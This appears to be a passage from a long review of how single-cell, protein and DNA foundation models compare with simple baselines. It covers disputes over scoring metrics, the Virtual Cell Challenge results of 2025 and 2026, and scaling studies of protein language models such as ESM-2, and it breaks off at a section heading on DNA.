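Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, ran a more direct test of pretraining at Pfizer. They trained scGPT on perturbation data from its pretrained weights and from random ones, with everything else the same and ten runs on each of three datasets. The average scores differed by 0.004, well within chance variation. Removing the Transformer layers as well barely changed the score, and the full model took about twenty times as long to train. Despite its title, the study offers only weak evidence that foundation models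 are effective. Transformers may have a slight advantage on some correlations, but it varies by dataset.

Wong and colleagues also built a baseline from one piece of textbook biology. It predicts the training mean for every gene except the one altered in the experiment. For that gene, it predicts zero if the gene was switched off and twice the mean if it was turned up. This "CRISPR-informed mean" beat scGPT by 0.11 and GEARS by 0.08 on the correlation between predicted and observed changes. They do not recommend it for finding drugs, because it does not represent how one gene affects another and is useless when the target is unknown. They offer it as a minimum standard that a useful model should beat.

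Frozen embeddings do contain some information about how cells respond to perturbation. In *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category*, Shoeibi and Yousefi (2026) set their rules for success before seeing the Geneformer test results, then applied the same rules to scGPT and UCE. The task was easier than predicting the result of an unseen experiment, because the model received the perturbed cells and had to estimate how strongly they had responded. In K562 cells, Geneformer's embeddings explained 79% of the variation, compared with 77% for ordinary expression values and 54% for random vectors of the same length. Geneformer's lead over expression values was too inconsistent across training runs to meet the rules, and scGPT and UCE scored lower than expression values.

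The gap-filling task may be part of the problem. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify which gene the experimenters had altered. The probes did worse on embeddings from UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer than on plain PCA of the same cells. The researchers argue that most of a cell's expression stays the same after a perturbation, so training a model to reproduce all of it does little to make the model retain the small part that changed. They were introducing a rival model designed to separate the changed part from the rest, but the probe result doesn't depend on whether that model works.

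Weak data might also explain the foundation models' results, but the evidence is mixed. Wong and colleagues found that a popular ready-made version of Adamson and colleagues' dataset labelled some altered cells as controls. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used the same file, but correcting it hardly changed Wong and colleagues' scores. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledged that four datasets from laboratory cell lines are a narrow basis for comparison, that they had not removed perturbations that may have failed, and that Geneformer's developers had kept cancer cells out of its training data. They also capped fine-tuning at three days. Some of their other choices favoured the models. They gave UCE and scBERT the true expression of the altered genes, and they asked the models' developers to review their code. CPA's developers sent a correction, which made CPA's results worse.

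### The dispute over metrics

The main reply to these findings is that the common measures for scoring such predictions can mislead. The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge, a contest in forecasting perturbation experiments, also have to choose a measure. One popular measure, Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and observed changes from control. It ignores the overall size of the changes, so a prediction with every change half as large as it should be can still score a perfect 1.

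Its bigger weakness is that perturbed cells often differ from control cells in the same way, whichever gene the experimenters altered. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, measured this "systematic variation" in ten datasets. In RPE1 cells, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. The researchers attribute this to the many perturbations that destabilise chromosomes, which cause these cells to pause. A model that had learned only that perturbed cells pause would look skilful on most genes in that dataset. Across the ten datasets, systematic variation correlated with Pearson delta at 0.91 for scGPT and 0.95 for GEARS. For unseen single genes, the mean baseline, which captures only this variation, beat both models in all ten.

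The researchers then measured changes from the average perturbed cell to cancel out shared effects. Every method scored much lower on unseen genes, with fine-tuned scGPT marginally ahead. It also partly predicted whether altering an unseen gene would make chromosomes unstable, scoring 0.73 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. No other method did substantially better than chance. scGPT has therefore learned a limited but real signal. Viñas Torné and colleagues suggest that this signal may come from pretraining on atlases, but Wong and colleagues found no contribution from pretraining when they started scGPT from random weights and used other measures.

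Systematic variation cannot explain the main result of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, because their error measure does not use control cells as a reference. But measures of this type favor hedged predictions. Suppose a gene rises by 1 after half of all perturbations and does not change after the rest. The mean baseline always predicts 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. A model that predicts either 0 or 1 and is right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.30, so it scores worse than a baseline that makes the same prediction for every perturbation.

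*Diversity by Design* (2025) therefore argues for weighting each measure towards the genes that respond and for calibrating it before use. Calibration means checking that the measure separates a bad prediction, which can be the training mean, from a good one, which comes from resampling real cells that received the same perturbation, as Palla explains in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*. A measure that scores the two about equally could not identify a good model either. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Miller and colleagues conclude that the negative findings stem largely from "limitations of benchmarking metrics". Wolfgang Huber, who co-wrote the original comparison, presented Systema and the Miller proposal side by side in 2025 workshop slides from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory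 (EMBL).

The criticism is fair but limited. In the example, a model that is right 70% of the time could predict 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 1 and 0, which would cut its squared error to 0.21, below the mean baseline's. Training on squared error, as scGPT does, favors such cautious predictions, so a model that had learned enough about unseen genes should still beat the mean baseline. Beating "uninformative" baselines is also a low bar. A model can beat the mean and still lose to the additive baseline, which uses the measured effects of both genes, or to the best linear model, which uses another perturbation experiment.

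Alternative measures also have problems. *PerturBench* (2024) criticized several early benchmarks, including the first version of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' study, for relying on squared error alone. It argued for adding rank scores, which test whether a prediction is closer to the observed effect of its own perturbation than the other predictions are. When Wong and colleagues applied a rank score, the CRISPR-informed mean beat all the deep models by a wide margin. Yet its predictions differ between perturbations only in the altered gene, whose change is known in advance.

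Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, show how much the verdict can depend on the choice of measure. They combined scGPT with a perturbation predictor called STATE and trained the resulting model on simulated cells with 128 genes. It scored 0.962 out of 1 on whether its predictions lay closest to the correct perturbation, but its average error was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for the mean baseline. The model might be useful to a laboratory sorting candidate genes by their effects, but a laboratory that needed the size of each effect would do better with the mean. The review by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues recommends choosing the measure by the intended application, and says that "the jury is still out" on the newer metrics.

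The simple baselines also score far below the best possible result. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), an average of the training responses reached a correlation of 0.267 on one large dataset, while GEARS reached 0.076. A method that used the true answer to find the most similar perturbations in the training data reached 0.592. GEARS has no atlas pretraining, so this comparison is not evidence about foundation models, but it does show that the known perturbations contain a good deal of information that the average does not use.

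### Labelling cells

Foundation models do better at describing cells than at predicting how they respond to perturbation, which is a severe test. Souza and Mehta compared several of these models, without fine-tuning, with simple pipelines on three labelling tasks. They scored each method by macro F1, which combines missed cells and false alarms into a score for each cell type and then averages over the types, so a rare type counts as much as a common one.

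The baseline pipeline for human cell types ranks the genes within each cell, keeps the most informative ones, applies PCA and fits a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into probabilities. It scored 0.887 across 26 tissues, while the same kind of classifier on embeddings from TranscriptFormer scored 0.911. The gain comes largely from a small group of closely related cell types that are the hardest to label by other means. The small average gain may therefore understate TranscriptFormer's value to an immunologist, who has to tell one kind of T cell from another.

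To identify cells infected with the virus that causes COVID-19, the simple pipeline grouped similar cells and trained a separate classifier for each group. It scored 0.850, higher than most of the foundation models and close to TranscriptFormer. The foundation models' embeddings went into an ordinary logistic regression, so the pipeline's score may partly reflect a better classifier rather than a better description of the cells.

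The simple approach beat the cell models most clearly at transferring labels between species. The task was to label seven types of testis cell in one mammal using labelled cells from another, across eight species from humans to the platypus. Souza and Mehta's own method, scTOP, averages the labelled cells of each type into a reference profile and labels each new cell by its closest match. Its average score was 0.679, compared with 0.639 for Geneformer and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer. They tested the version of TranscriptFormer that its developers trained on human cells alone, but the developers' claims about evolution rest mainly on versions trained on many species. The result therefore counts against transfer from human data but doesn't settle whether broader pretraining would help.

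Souza and Mehta suggest that simple methods do about as well as cell models because cell types lie close to a flat surface in the space of gene expression, so a flexible model has little extra structure to capture. In the human testis data, straight-line distances between cells had a correlation above 0.9 with distances measured along the data. In Tabula Sapiens, the atlas behind the 26-tissue test, the correlation was only 0.55 for ear tissue, so the explanation probably does not hold equally well everywhere.

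The evidence is inconsistent on whether fine-tuning helps cell models outperform simple baselines. The review by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues describes a benchmark in which pretraining on more than 20 million cells brought no improvement on test cells like those in the training set, but did help on smaller datasets and on unfamiliar ones. Theory predicts this pattern when labels are scarce. But the review also cites work by Boiarsky and others in which logistic regression matched fine-tuned scGPT even with few labels.

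*Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and found none that was best in general. One of them, scGPT-spatial, is a version of scGPT trained further on tissue maps. Without any labels, it grouped the main cell types of the aorta almost as experts had, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On dendritic cells, a family of closely related immune cells, it scored 0.47. Two further rounds of pretraining on the dendritic data raised that score to 0.68, but the same extra training lowered another model's score, Nicheformer's, from 0.21 to 0.14.

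The models again ranked differently on perturbation prediction. Chen and colleagues tested four models on this task, and all reproduced overall expression with a correlation of about 0.98 or better, which is unremarkable because the expression of most genes hardly changes. For the changes in expression, the best correlation in the largest dataset was 0.38. GenePT, which draws its gene embeddings from written descriptions and is not pretrained on cells, did best on perturbations of gene pairs, though it was the weakest at grouping cells without labels. The comparison includes no simple baseline, so it can help a laboratory choose among these models but doesn't show whether PCA would have done as well.

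## Blind competition: predicting cells no model has seen perturbed

In a blind competition, an organiser rather than the competitors chooses the measures, runs new experiments, keeps the results secret and scores everyone's predictions against them. No model can have learned the answers in training, because nobody has published them. Each team also works on its own method, so a losing team cannot blame a critic for setting its model up badly. The best-known example is CASP, where researchers predict the shapes of proteins before the measured structures are published, and where Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became famous.

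A competition shows less clearly than a controlled experiment why a method works, because teams differ in data, skill and computing power, and a good score reflects the whole system. Wong and colleagues could tell how little pretraining contributed to scGPT because they changed nothing else. Teams also build whatever the scoring rewards, which mattered a great deal in cell biology's first big contest.

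### 2025: new genes in one cell line

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest inspired by CASP. The institute also builds its own models, the best known of which is State. *Arc's Virtual Cell Initiative* describes State as having two modules. One places a cell on a map of cell states, and the other predicts how a drug or a genetic change will shift the cell's gene expression. Arc trained State on observational data from 167 million cells and on more than 100 million perturbed cells from 70 human cell contexts.

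For the 2025 contest, Arc's scientists suppressed 300 genes one at a time in about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells from the H1 line. They used CRISPR interference, which turns down a gene's activity without cutting the DNA. Arc Institute's *Behind the Data of the Virtual Cell Challenge* explains that they chose H1 because it differs from the long-cultured lines, such as K562, that dominate public data. Entrants received the measured responses to 150 of the knockdowns for training. Another 50 were used for a live leaderboard and 100 for the final ranking, according to Kasianov (2025) in *Arc Institute Opens Virtual Cell Challenge With $175K in AI Benchmarking Prizes*. More than 1,200 teams submitted results.

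Arc scored the predictions in three ways. A discrimination score tested whether each predicted response was closest to the measured response to the same knockdown. A differential expression score tested whether the model picked the right genes as rising or falling. Mean absolute error measured the average miss across all genes. Almost every model did worse on mean absolute error than a baseline that predicts the average, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*. Arc had expected the baseline to be hard to beat, since much of the variation in raw counts is noise. But the rules did not penalise a team for falling below the baseline, however far it fell.

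That gave entrants a way to raise their scores by multiplying their predictions. Suppose knockdown A raises two genes by 1 each, while knockdown B changes them by +0.1 and −0.1. A model predicts that A will raise both genes by only 0.2. The total distance from this prediction to the true response is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the prediction fails the discrimination test. If the prediction is multiplied by ten, the distances become 2 and 4, and it passes. Multiplying adds no new information, and it increases the average error per gene from 0.8 to 1.0. It improves the ranking because, once predictions are large, the ranking depends almost entirely on whether the predicted directions of change are right.

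One of the competing teams published this analysis during the contest, and Arc accepted it but added that a team still needed real biological signal to reach the top. A harsher critique, gmdbioinformatics's *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, reported that simple transformations multiplied some scores and that even random data, once transformed, could beat leading models. In *How did we get a regression model to the top*, the biotechnology company Turbine, whose regression model placed near the top, defended the contest's measures as a reasonable first attempt, given that the right measure depends on what a laboratory wants the prediction for.

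The winners, from the company BioMap Research, used a pretrained cell model built on an improved version of scFoundation's design. They also gave it two simple statistics from the training data: each gene's average expression and how often it had responded to a knockdown. They explained that purely AI-based approaches "did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on differential expression and absolute error. Xi Peng of Sichuan University came second with an ordinary neural network. Team Outlier came third with a statistical method that borrowed measured responses from other cell lines, gave more weight to similar lines, and rescaled the result to suit the discrimination score.

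The two leading entries shared one pretrained component, protein-model embeddings that described the suppressed genes. Arc Institute found that such embeddings helped across the top teams. This is a modest success for broad reuse, because the protein models' developers were not training them for this field.

Late in the contest Arc added a Generalist Prize, for which it ranked the 50 best entries on seven measures instead of three. Altos Labs, which studies the biology of ageing, won it with a model that learns to move a cell's expression values step by step towards their perturbed state. The team pretrained the model on about 7 million cells from public sources and the company's own perturbation screens, then fine-tuned it for H1. This is the best evidence among the 2025 results for pretraining followed by adaptation, although the pretraining data already included some perturbation data.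 Arc concluded overall that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure.

### 2026: familiar genes in new cell lines

Biologists most need predictions for cells they cannot easily experiment on, such as rare types, or diseased cells that do not survive unchanged in a dish. The 2025 contest did not test this, because entrants had training data from the same cells they were predicting. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) therefore announced a contest with no training set. Arc ran its knockdown experiments in six cell lines from different tissues, three for the live leaderboard and three for the final. For each line, teams received only unperturbed cells and the list of genes, and could use any outside data. The final covered 300 knockdowns in its three lines.

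Arc also replaced the three measures with an average of six. A score of 0 now meant doing no better than predicting the average response to all the knockdowns, and 1 meant doing as well as a repeat of the experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, report that the median entry on the live leaderboard scored 0.071. Among the entries ranked 2 to 11, the typical score on the squared-error measure was 0.51. Leading teams had beaten the kind of baseline that almost no one beat in 2025, though the new squared-error measure corrects for sampling noise, so the tests differ.

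DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese press report that draws on Arc's own analysis, gives the final results. The gap between first and second place was more than five times the gap between second and seventh.

| Place | Team | Score | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BioInsight AI Lab (Illumina) | 0.4399 | Statistical pooling of experiments, with the company's own atlas of perturbed cells |
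| 2 | FlowState (two independent researchers) | 0.3348 | Public perturbation data and purpose-built modules, with no pretrained foundation model |
| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | A foundation model, X-Cell, combined with measured responses |

Although the cell lines were new, most of the 300 genes had already been perturbed in other lines. Public screens in K562 cells covered 277 of them, and data from two other human lines, HCT116 and HEK293T, covered 298. The practical problem was how to use responses measured in one kind of cell to predict those in another, and all five leading teams started from real measurements.

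To see how the adjustment works for one gene, suppose a knockdown lowered gene B by 1.0 in K562 and by 0.4 in HCT116, and the new line's unperturbed cells look more like K562. Giving K562 three times the weight predicts a fall of 0.85. If the average knockdown lowers gene B by 0.25, the remaining 0.60 is specific to this one. Averaging across lines tends to weaken the specific part, so a team might enlarge it by a fifth, to 0.72, and add back the 0.25, for a final prediction of 0.97. The team would move figures based on few experiments closer to zero. Because the contest asked for individual cells, each team then had to generate a population whose average matched its prediction. Arc found that changing only this last step could move a score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

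Wang and colleagues documented how much such steps improved their score. Their entry was good but not a leading one, finishing 102nd of 807 in the final, and AI agents ran most of the search under the direction of a small human team. Averaging the responses of related public cell lines scored 0.108 on the live leaderboard, already above the median. Weighting the lines by similarity and enlarging the effects raised the score to 0.132. Predicting the size of each response separately from its direction raised it to 0.179, the largest single gain. More refinements and more public datasets raised it to 0.234, and the entry scored 0.220 on the final's hidden lines. Wang and colleagues also tried learned models with up to 190 million weights, and Stack, an Arc foundation model that takes cells from other lines as a prompt. Neither replaced the simpler pipeline, although the agents had spent weeks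 tuning that pipeline and far less time on the alternatives.

FlowState's result is stronger evidence for the same point. Sina Khodaveisi and Navid Bagheri had no laboratory and no pretrained model. They assembled 222 public perturbation datasets from 128 studies and 86 cell contexts, and spent much of their effort making them comparable, because differences between laboratories' methods can easily look like differences between cells. Separate modules then predicted the direction of each change, its size and the spread across individual cells.

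X-team used X-Cell, a large masked diffusion model, which learns to restore hidden parts of its input over several rounds. Xaira trained it on more than 37 million cells, including cells from its own perturbation experiments. The team combined X-Cell's predictions with measured CRISPR interference results and corrected the bias statistically before entering the result. X-Cell may have contributed a good deal to the score, but only X-team's own tests with and without it could show how much.

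Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, had the most data. Its Billion Cell Atlas records how cells from more than 200 disease-related lines respond to CRISPR perturbations, and the headline of Illumina (2026) described its win as "powered by" the atlas. Illumina used a form of meta-analysis, the technique medical researchers use to pool clinical trials, to weight each earlier experiment by its reliability. DeepTech's account suggests that FlowState took a broadly similar approach with public data, so better data probably explain much of Illumina's lead of 0.105. The contest doesn't prove this, because the teams' statistical methods also differed.

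Both sets of results agree with Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' earlier finding that perturbation data from another cell line help more than pretraining on ordinary cells. The results are evidence against the hope that a model could learn enough from unperturbed cells to make measured perturbations unnecessary, but not against large models in general, since State and X-Cell also learned partly from perturbation data.

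### Where the predictions failed

According to DeepTech, Arc found that the ten best models on the live leaderboard predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. For the same knockdown, the predicted responses in different lines had a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured responses. Measurement noise makes real responses look less alike than they are, so some of this gap comes from noise unless Arc's figure corrects for it. Still, one would expect such a gap from methods that start with an average of other cells' responses. David Burke, a member of Arc's AI advisory council, said at the awards event that current models did not yet add much to a real measurement from another cell line.

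The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown typically altered the expression of 22 to 44 genes in the experiments, while the median was about 500 for Illumina's predictions and between 122 and 136 for X-team's. A biologist who used either list to choose genes for follow-up would pursue many false leads. Illumina's entry won despite being the worse of the two on this point, which shows that an average of six measures can hide a serious fault.

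Performance also fell on the most responsive of the final cell lines. In U-87MG, a brain cancer line, the median knockdown altered 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two. Across 638 teams, rankings on the live leaderboard and in the final were fairly similar, but they changed more among the top teams. For instance, FlowState rose from fifth to second, and X-team fell from second to third.

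### New genes, drugs and patients

Neither contest tested a gene that nobody had perturbed before. The 2026 rules required predictions for new cells, but nearly all the genes had been perturbed in other cells. In 2025 the final knockdowns were new to H1, but Team Outlier came third by using responses from other lines, so earlier experiments must have covered many of those genes. That method can't be used for a gene with no earlier measurements, and a pretrained model might be much more useful there. The contests also didn't test combinations of genes or drugs, which can hit several proteins at once. They used laboratory cell lines, so the rare and diseased cells that motivated the 2026 design remain untested.

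The newest evidence on some of these cases favours a pretrained model. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at Google DeepMind on 564 million cells, then fine-tuned it on about 16,000 perturbations, including drugs, gene knockdowns and immune signals. CellGemma predicts only how a response differs from the average, so its training focuses on effects that most perturbations do not share. The researchers tested it in 32 settings, including unseen drugs, unseen genes and unseen patients. It recovered 49% of the signal achievable given experimental noise, compared with 33% for predicting the average response and 31% for the best published model of similar breadth.

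CellGemma's developers chose the datasets and scored their own model, so these tests were not blind. They then used the model to search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more GPNMB, a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In new experiments, some of the chosen compounds, none of them in the training data, raised GPNMB and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. The value of such a search to a drug laboratory depends on how much more often the model's choices work than those of a simpler method.

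## Scaling experiments: protein and DNA models

The cell contests compared finished systems, so they can't show whether a bigger model trained on more cells would have won. Language models improved greatly with size, as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed, and developers of protein and DNA models hoped for similar gains.

Researchers use scaling studies to test whether more pretraining improves a model's performance on other tasks. They train several versions of one design that differ only in the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training, then score each version on tasks it did not train on. If the score on a task rises steadily, pretraining is teaching the model something the task needs, and a larger model will probably do better. If the score levels off, extra pretraining only improves the model's predictions on the pretraining task. Proteins suit these studies because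 developers have released the same model in many sizes, and because a protein sequence is an accurate string of letters, unlike a table of gene-expression counts.

### Scoring a mutation without labels

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds, each written as a letter. To train ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models, the developers chose 15% of the letters in each sequence at random. They hid most of these, replaced a few with random letters and left a few unchanged, and the model had to predict the original letter at every chosen position. The training sequences come from across the tree of life and need no labels.

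The trained model can then judge a mutation it has never seen measured. A biologist hides one position, reads off the probability the model gives to each amino acid there, and calculates

score = ln p(mutant) − ln p(original)

Suppose the position holds valine, an oily amino acid, in the tightly packed core of an enzyme. The model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to valine, 0.15 to the similarly shaped isoleucine, and 0.003 to aspartate, which carries an electric charge. Changing valine to isoleucine scores ln(0.15/0.60), or −1.4. Changing it to aspartate scores ln(0.003/0.60), or −5.3, so the model ranks that mutation as much more harmful. This is zero-shot prediction, and it relies on the assumption that organisms with badly broken proteins tend to die out, so an amino acid that rarely appears in a given setting is probably harmful there.

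Laboratories can check the ranking with deep mutational scanning, which makes thousands of variants of one protein and measures how well each works. *ProteinGym*, by Notin, Kollasch and colleagues, collects 217 of these experiments and is the field's standard benchmark. The usual measure is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

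### Structure improves with scale

These models have been most successful at predicting protein shape, and their training task explains much of that success. Two amino acids far apart in the chain may touch once the protein folds. If one mutates, the protein may keep working only if its partner changes too, so the two vary together over evolution. A model trained to predict a missing amino acid does better if it uses the partner, so it learns which positions touch.

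AlphaFold2 used the same pattern explicitly. It reads a multiple sequence alignment, which lists versions of one protein from many species in rows, matched position by position. The ESM developers bet that a large enough language model could absorb this information in training and then work from a single sequence. Their latest model, ESMC, was trained on 2.8 billion sequences, according to Latent Space's *ESM*, and its largest version has 6 billion weights. Biohub, the research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, developed ESMC.

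The developers measured how much structure each size of ESMC had learned by fitting a logistic regression to its attention maps, which record the positions the model consults when it fills in another. According to slides by dvelopery0115 on the preprint, they fitted this probe to only 20 examples and tested it on 20,775, scoring contacts between positions at least 24 letters apart. With so few examples, the probe itself can contribute little. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* states that larger versions are better at this long-range structure. Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* describes the relation as log-linear, so each tenfold increase in training computation adds about the same amount to the quality of the folded structures.

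Biohub built a structure predictor, ESMFold2, on top of ESMC. It was tested on predicting how antibodies attach to their targets, which is hard for AlphaFold because antibodies mutate too fast for useful alignments. Neurohive reports that ESMFold2 predicted 50% of these complexes acceptably from single sequences, while AlphaFold3 predicted 47% with alignments. Each figure has a margin of 2 points, so the two are about equal. Adding alignments raised ESMFold2 to 53%. Matching the leading specialist model without alignments is impressive, but, as Latent Space points out, the structures used to train ESMFold2 included AlphaFold2's predictions, so it still learned from alignments indirectly.

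The comparison with AlphaFold3 is also weak evidence about scale. ESMFold2 uses a different language model, folding network and training data, and any of these could account for its score. Comparisons between generations of ESM have the same problem, because ESMC was trained on different data from ESM-2. The curve across sizes of ESMC is much better evidence, since the recipe stays broadly the same.

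Larger protein models may be gaining something narrower than an understanding of how proteins fold. *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (2026) describes a test that applied a letter-for-letter cipher to the amino acids. The cipher preserves the pattern of which positions vary together, so a method that only counts letters in an alignment gives the same answer. On ubiquitin, a small and much-studied protein, 74% of the contacts that ESM-2 predicted were real, compared with 32% for a statistical model fitted to that protein's family. After the cipher, ESM-2 fell below the statistical model. Larger versions of ESM-2 coped no better with an arbitrary cipher. The overlap in predictions was 0.042 for the 8-million-weight version and 0.035 for the 3-billion-weight version. This doesn't make ESM-2 less useful, since biologists don't need predictions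 for enciphered proteins, but it suggests that the model has learned a great deal about particular amino acids and families rather than a general method for finding contacts.

### Mutation scores peak at a middling size

*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared six sizes of ESM-2, from 8 million to 15 billion weights, on 154 ProteinGym experiments. The 650-million-weight version ranked mutations better than both larger ones. Two other model families showed the same pattern.

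| Family | Sizes that did best | Larger sizes that did worse |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 3 billion, 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion, 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion, 3 billion | 10 billion, 46 billion |

Hou and colleagues trace the decline to overconfidence. Larger models do better at the practice task because they put more probability on the letter that is really there. Suppose a large model gives valine a probability of 0.999 in the earlier example. The other nineteen amino acids share the remaining 0.001, so no mutation at that position can score above −6.9. If the model's probabilities are this extreme at nearly every position, its scores no longer separate the positions that tolerate change from those that do not. A tiny model fails in the opposite way. If it gives each amino acid a probability of 0.05, every mutation scores 0.

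PTEN, a human protein that suppresses tumours, shows both failures. About 20% of its mutations were harmful in the experiments. The smallest ESM-2 scored most mutations near zero, the largest scored most as strongly harmful, and both had correlations below 0.3 with the measurements. The version with 150 million parameters separated harmful from harmless mutations much as the experiments did, with correlations of 0.55 for cell growth and 0.46 for stability. Across all the experiments, models of any size did best when they gave the original letters a typical probability of about 0.3. Five copies of an earlier model, ESM-1v, differed only in their random starting point and the order of the training data, yet they gave substantially different probabilities to the sequences of about a tenth of the proteins. Developers usually train a very large model only once, so part of any difference between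 two sizes may be due to chance.

Hou and colleagues also compared ESM-2 with EVE, a much smaller network trained separately on the alignment for each protein family. They took the 10% of positions each model was most certain about, which should be the most sensitive to mutation, and counted how many of the 19 possible mutations at each one were harmful. The average was 12.8 for EVE, 8.5 for the smallest ESM-2 and 9.0 for the largest ESM-2, which has nearly 1,900 times as many weights as the smallest.

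The decline has exceptions. Larger models still do better on viral proteins, which are rare in the training data. Hou and colleagues explain that the models have not yet become overconfident about these proteins. Larger models also tend to do better when researchers fine-tune them on measured mutations, because the prediction then no longer depends on the ratio of two probabilities. *ProtLingo* (2026), which introduces a more efficient protein model, offers a partial counterexample: larger conventional models generally scored best on ProteinGym and on FLIP, a benchmark for protein engineering. The model sizes and families a study includes can evidently affect its results, though a decline within three separate families is hard to attribute to a poor choice of models.

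Carlin objects in a blog post that researchers average the benchmark's 217 very different experiments, on growth, binding, catalysis and more, into a single number. Some experiments measure how well an engineered protein binds a new molecule that is not specified in the model's input. Pretraining cannot supply that missing information, so a flat average curve may combine tasks that still improve with tasks that never could.

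### How much of the gain comes from pretraining

Instead of using a protein model to rank mutations by probability, a laboratory with some measurements can train a small predictor on the model's embeddings. *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (Li, Amini and colleagues, 2024) reports 370 such experiments with two families of models, ESM and CARP, of up to about 650 million weights. The experiments compared embeddings from models of different sizes, from early and late layers, and, for CARP, from early and late in training. If pretraining teaches what a task needs, predictions should improve with larger models, later layers and more training.

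They used two controls to find out where any benefit came from. One was a network of the same design with random weights, which can help just by turning a sequence into a long and varied list of numbers. The other was the trained network with its weights shuffled, which kept their typical sizes but destroyed what the model had learned. The baseline was a plain encoding of the sequence, with no network.

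Only secondary structure prediction, which means deciding whether each amino acid sits in a helix, a strand or a loop, passed every check. On its three test sets, pretrained models beat the baseline and both controls, and improved with size, depth and training time. Pretraining also helped on five other tasks, including predicting the temperature at which a protein loses its shape and where in the cell it ends up, but results did not keep improving with scale. Most of the gain on these tasks came from the first three to five layers, even in models with more than thirty. Li and colleagues could not credit any gain on the remaining two tasks to pretraining. On one of them, predicting how well heavily mutated virus shells work after training on single mutations, pretrained models did not significantly beat random ones.

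Three of the five partly successful tasks improved with larger models, but on two of these three, networks with random weights improved by a similar proportion. A larger network produces a longer embedding, which gives the final predictor more input features even if the network has learned nothing. A study that varies only model size can therefore overstate the benefit of pretraining. Li and colleagues froze the models and added mostly linear predictors. Their experiments show that later layers added little to these embeddings, but they don't rule out that those layers are useful with other methods, such as full fine-tuning, which often scores higher.

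Models ten times larger have not changed the finding much. Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025), in *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, found that versions of ESM-2 and ESMC with about 600 million weights performed only slightly worse than those with 15 billion and 6 billion, respectively, and that larger models did not reliably perform better when labels were few. This is a problem for the promise of reuse, which was meant to help most when labels are scarce. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) examined the layers of ESM-2 and found that gains similarly diminish above 650 million weights, because the middle layers already score mutations well and the later ones add small refinements.

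### Adding evolution, structure and measurements

The best scores on ProteinGym now come from giving models more kinds of information. In a review of the field, arogozhnikov (2026) reports that scores level off above about a billion weights and fall above five billion, and that even very simple methods combining alignments with three-dimensional structure beat models with billions of weights. ProSST, which led the leaderboard, reads a coded description of the protein's structure alongside its sequence. It learned from 18.8 million predicted structures and performed best at about 110 million weights. It needs a protein's structure to make predictions, but this is less limiting than it once was because AlphaFold has predicted so many structures.

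The quality of the data matters too. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) used yearly snapshots of the public protein databases to test how much a decade of new sequences had helped. More text from the same proteins consistently improved predictions, according to arogozhnikov, but adding newly discovered proteins sometimes made them worse. In one protein family, a set of measured mutations could replace ten years of collecting sequences from nature.

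*Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* describes ProGen3, a family of protein models scaled up to 46 billion weights and trained on 1.5 trillion amino acids. Without labels, the models' scores often peaked at about 3 billion weights, arogozhnikov notes, but after training on measured properties, scores usually kept rising with size. The larger models could also generate proteins from a wider range of families. Larger models may therefore store knowledge that they can use only after training on labels, though laboratories would still have to make the measurements they had hoped to avoid.

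*ProTEUS* (November 2026) combines all these ingredients in a model trained on measured mutations and each protein's evolutionary and structural context. Its developers gave similar training to PoET-2, a strong existing model that reads related proteins as a prompt, and PoET-2 reached a correlation of 0.861, below their own model's. In a matched comparison, removing the part of ProTEUS that directs attention to the mutated positions cut its correlation from 0.840 to 0.606, a larger effect than most changes in model size have. These scores cannot be compared with the zero-shot scores because the models were trained on measured mutations.

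### DNA: labels against scale

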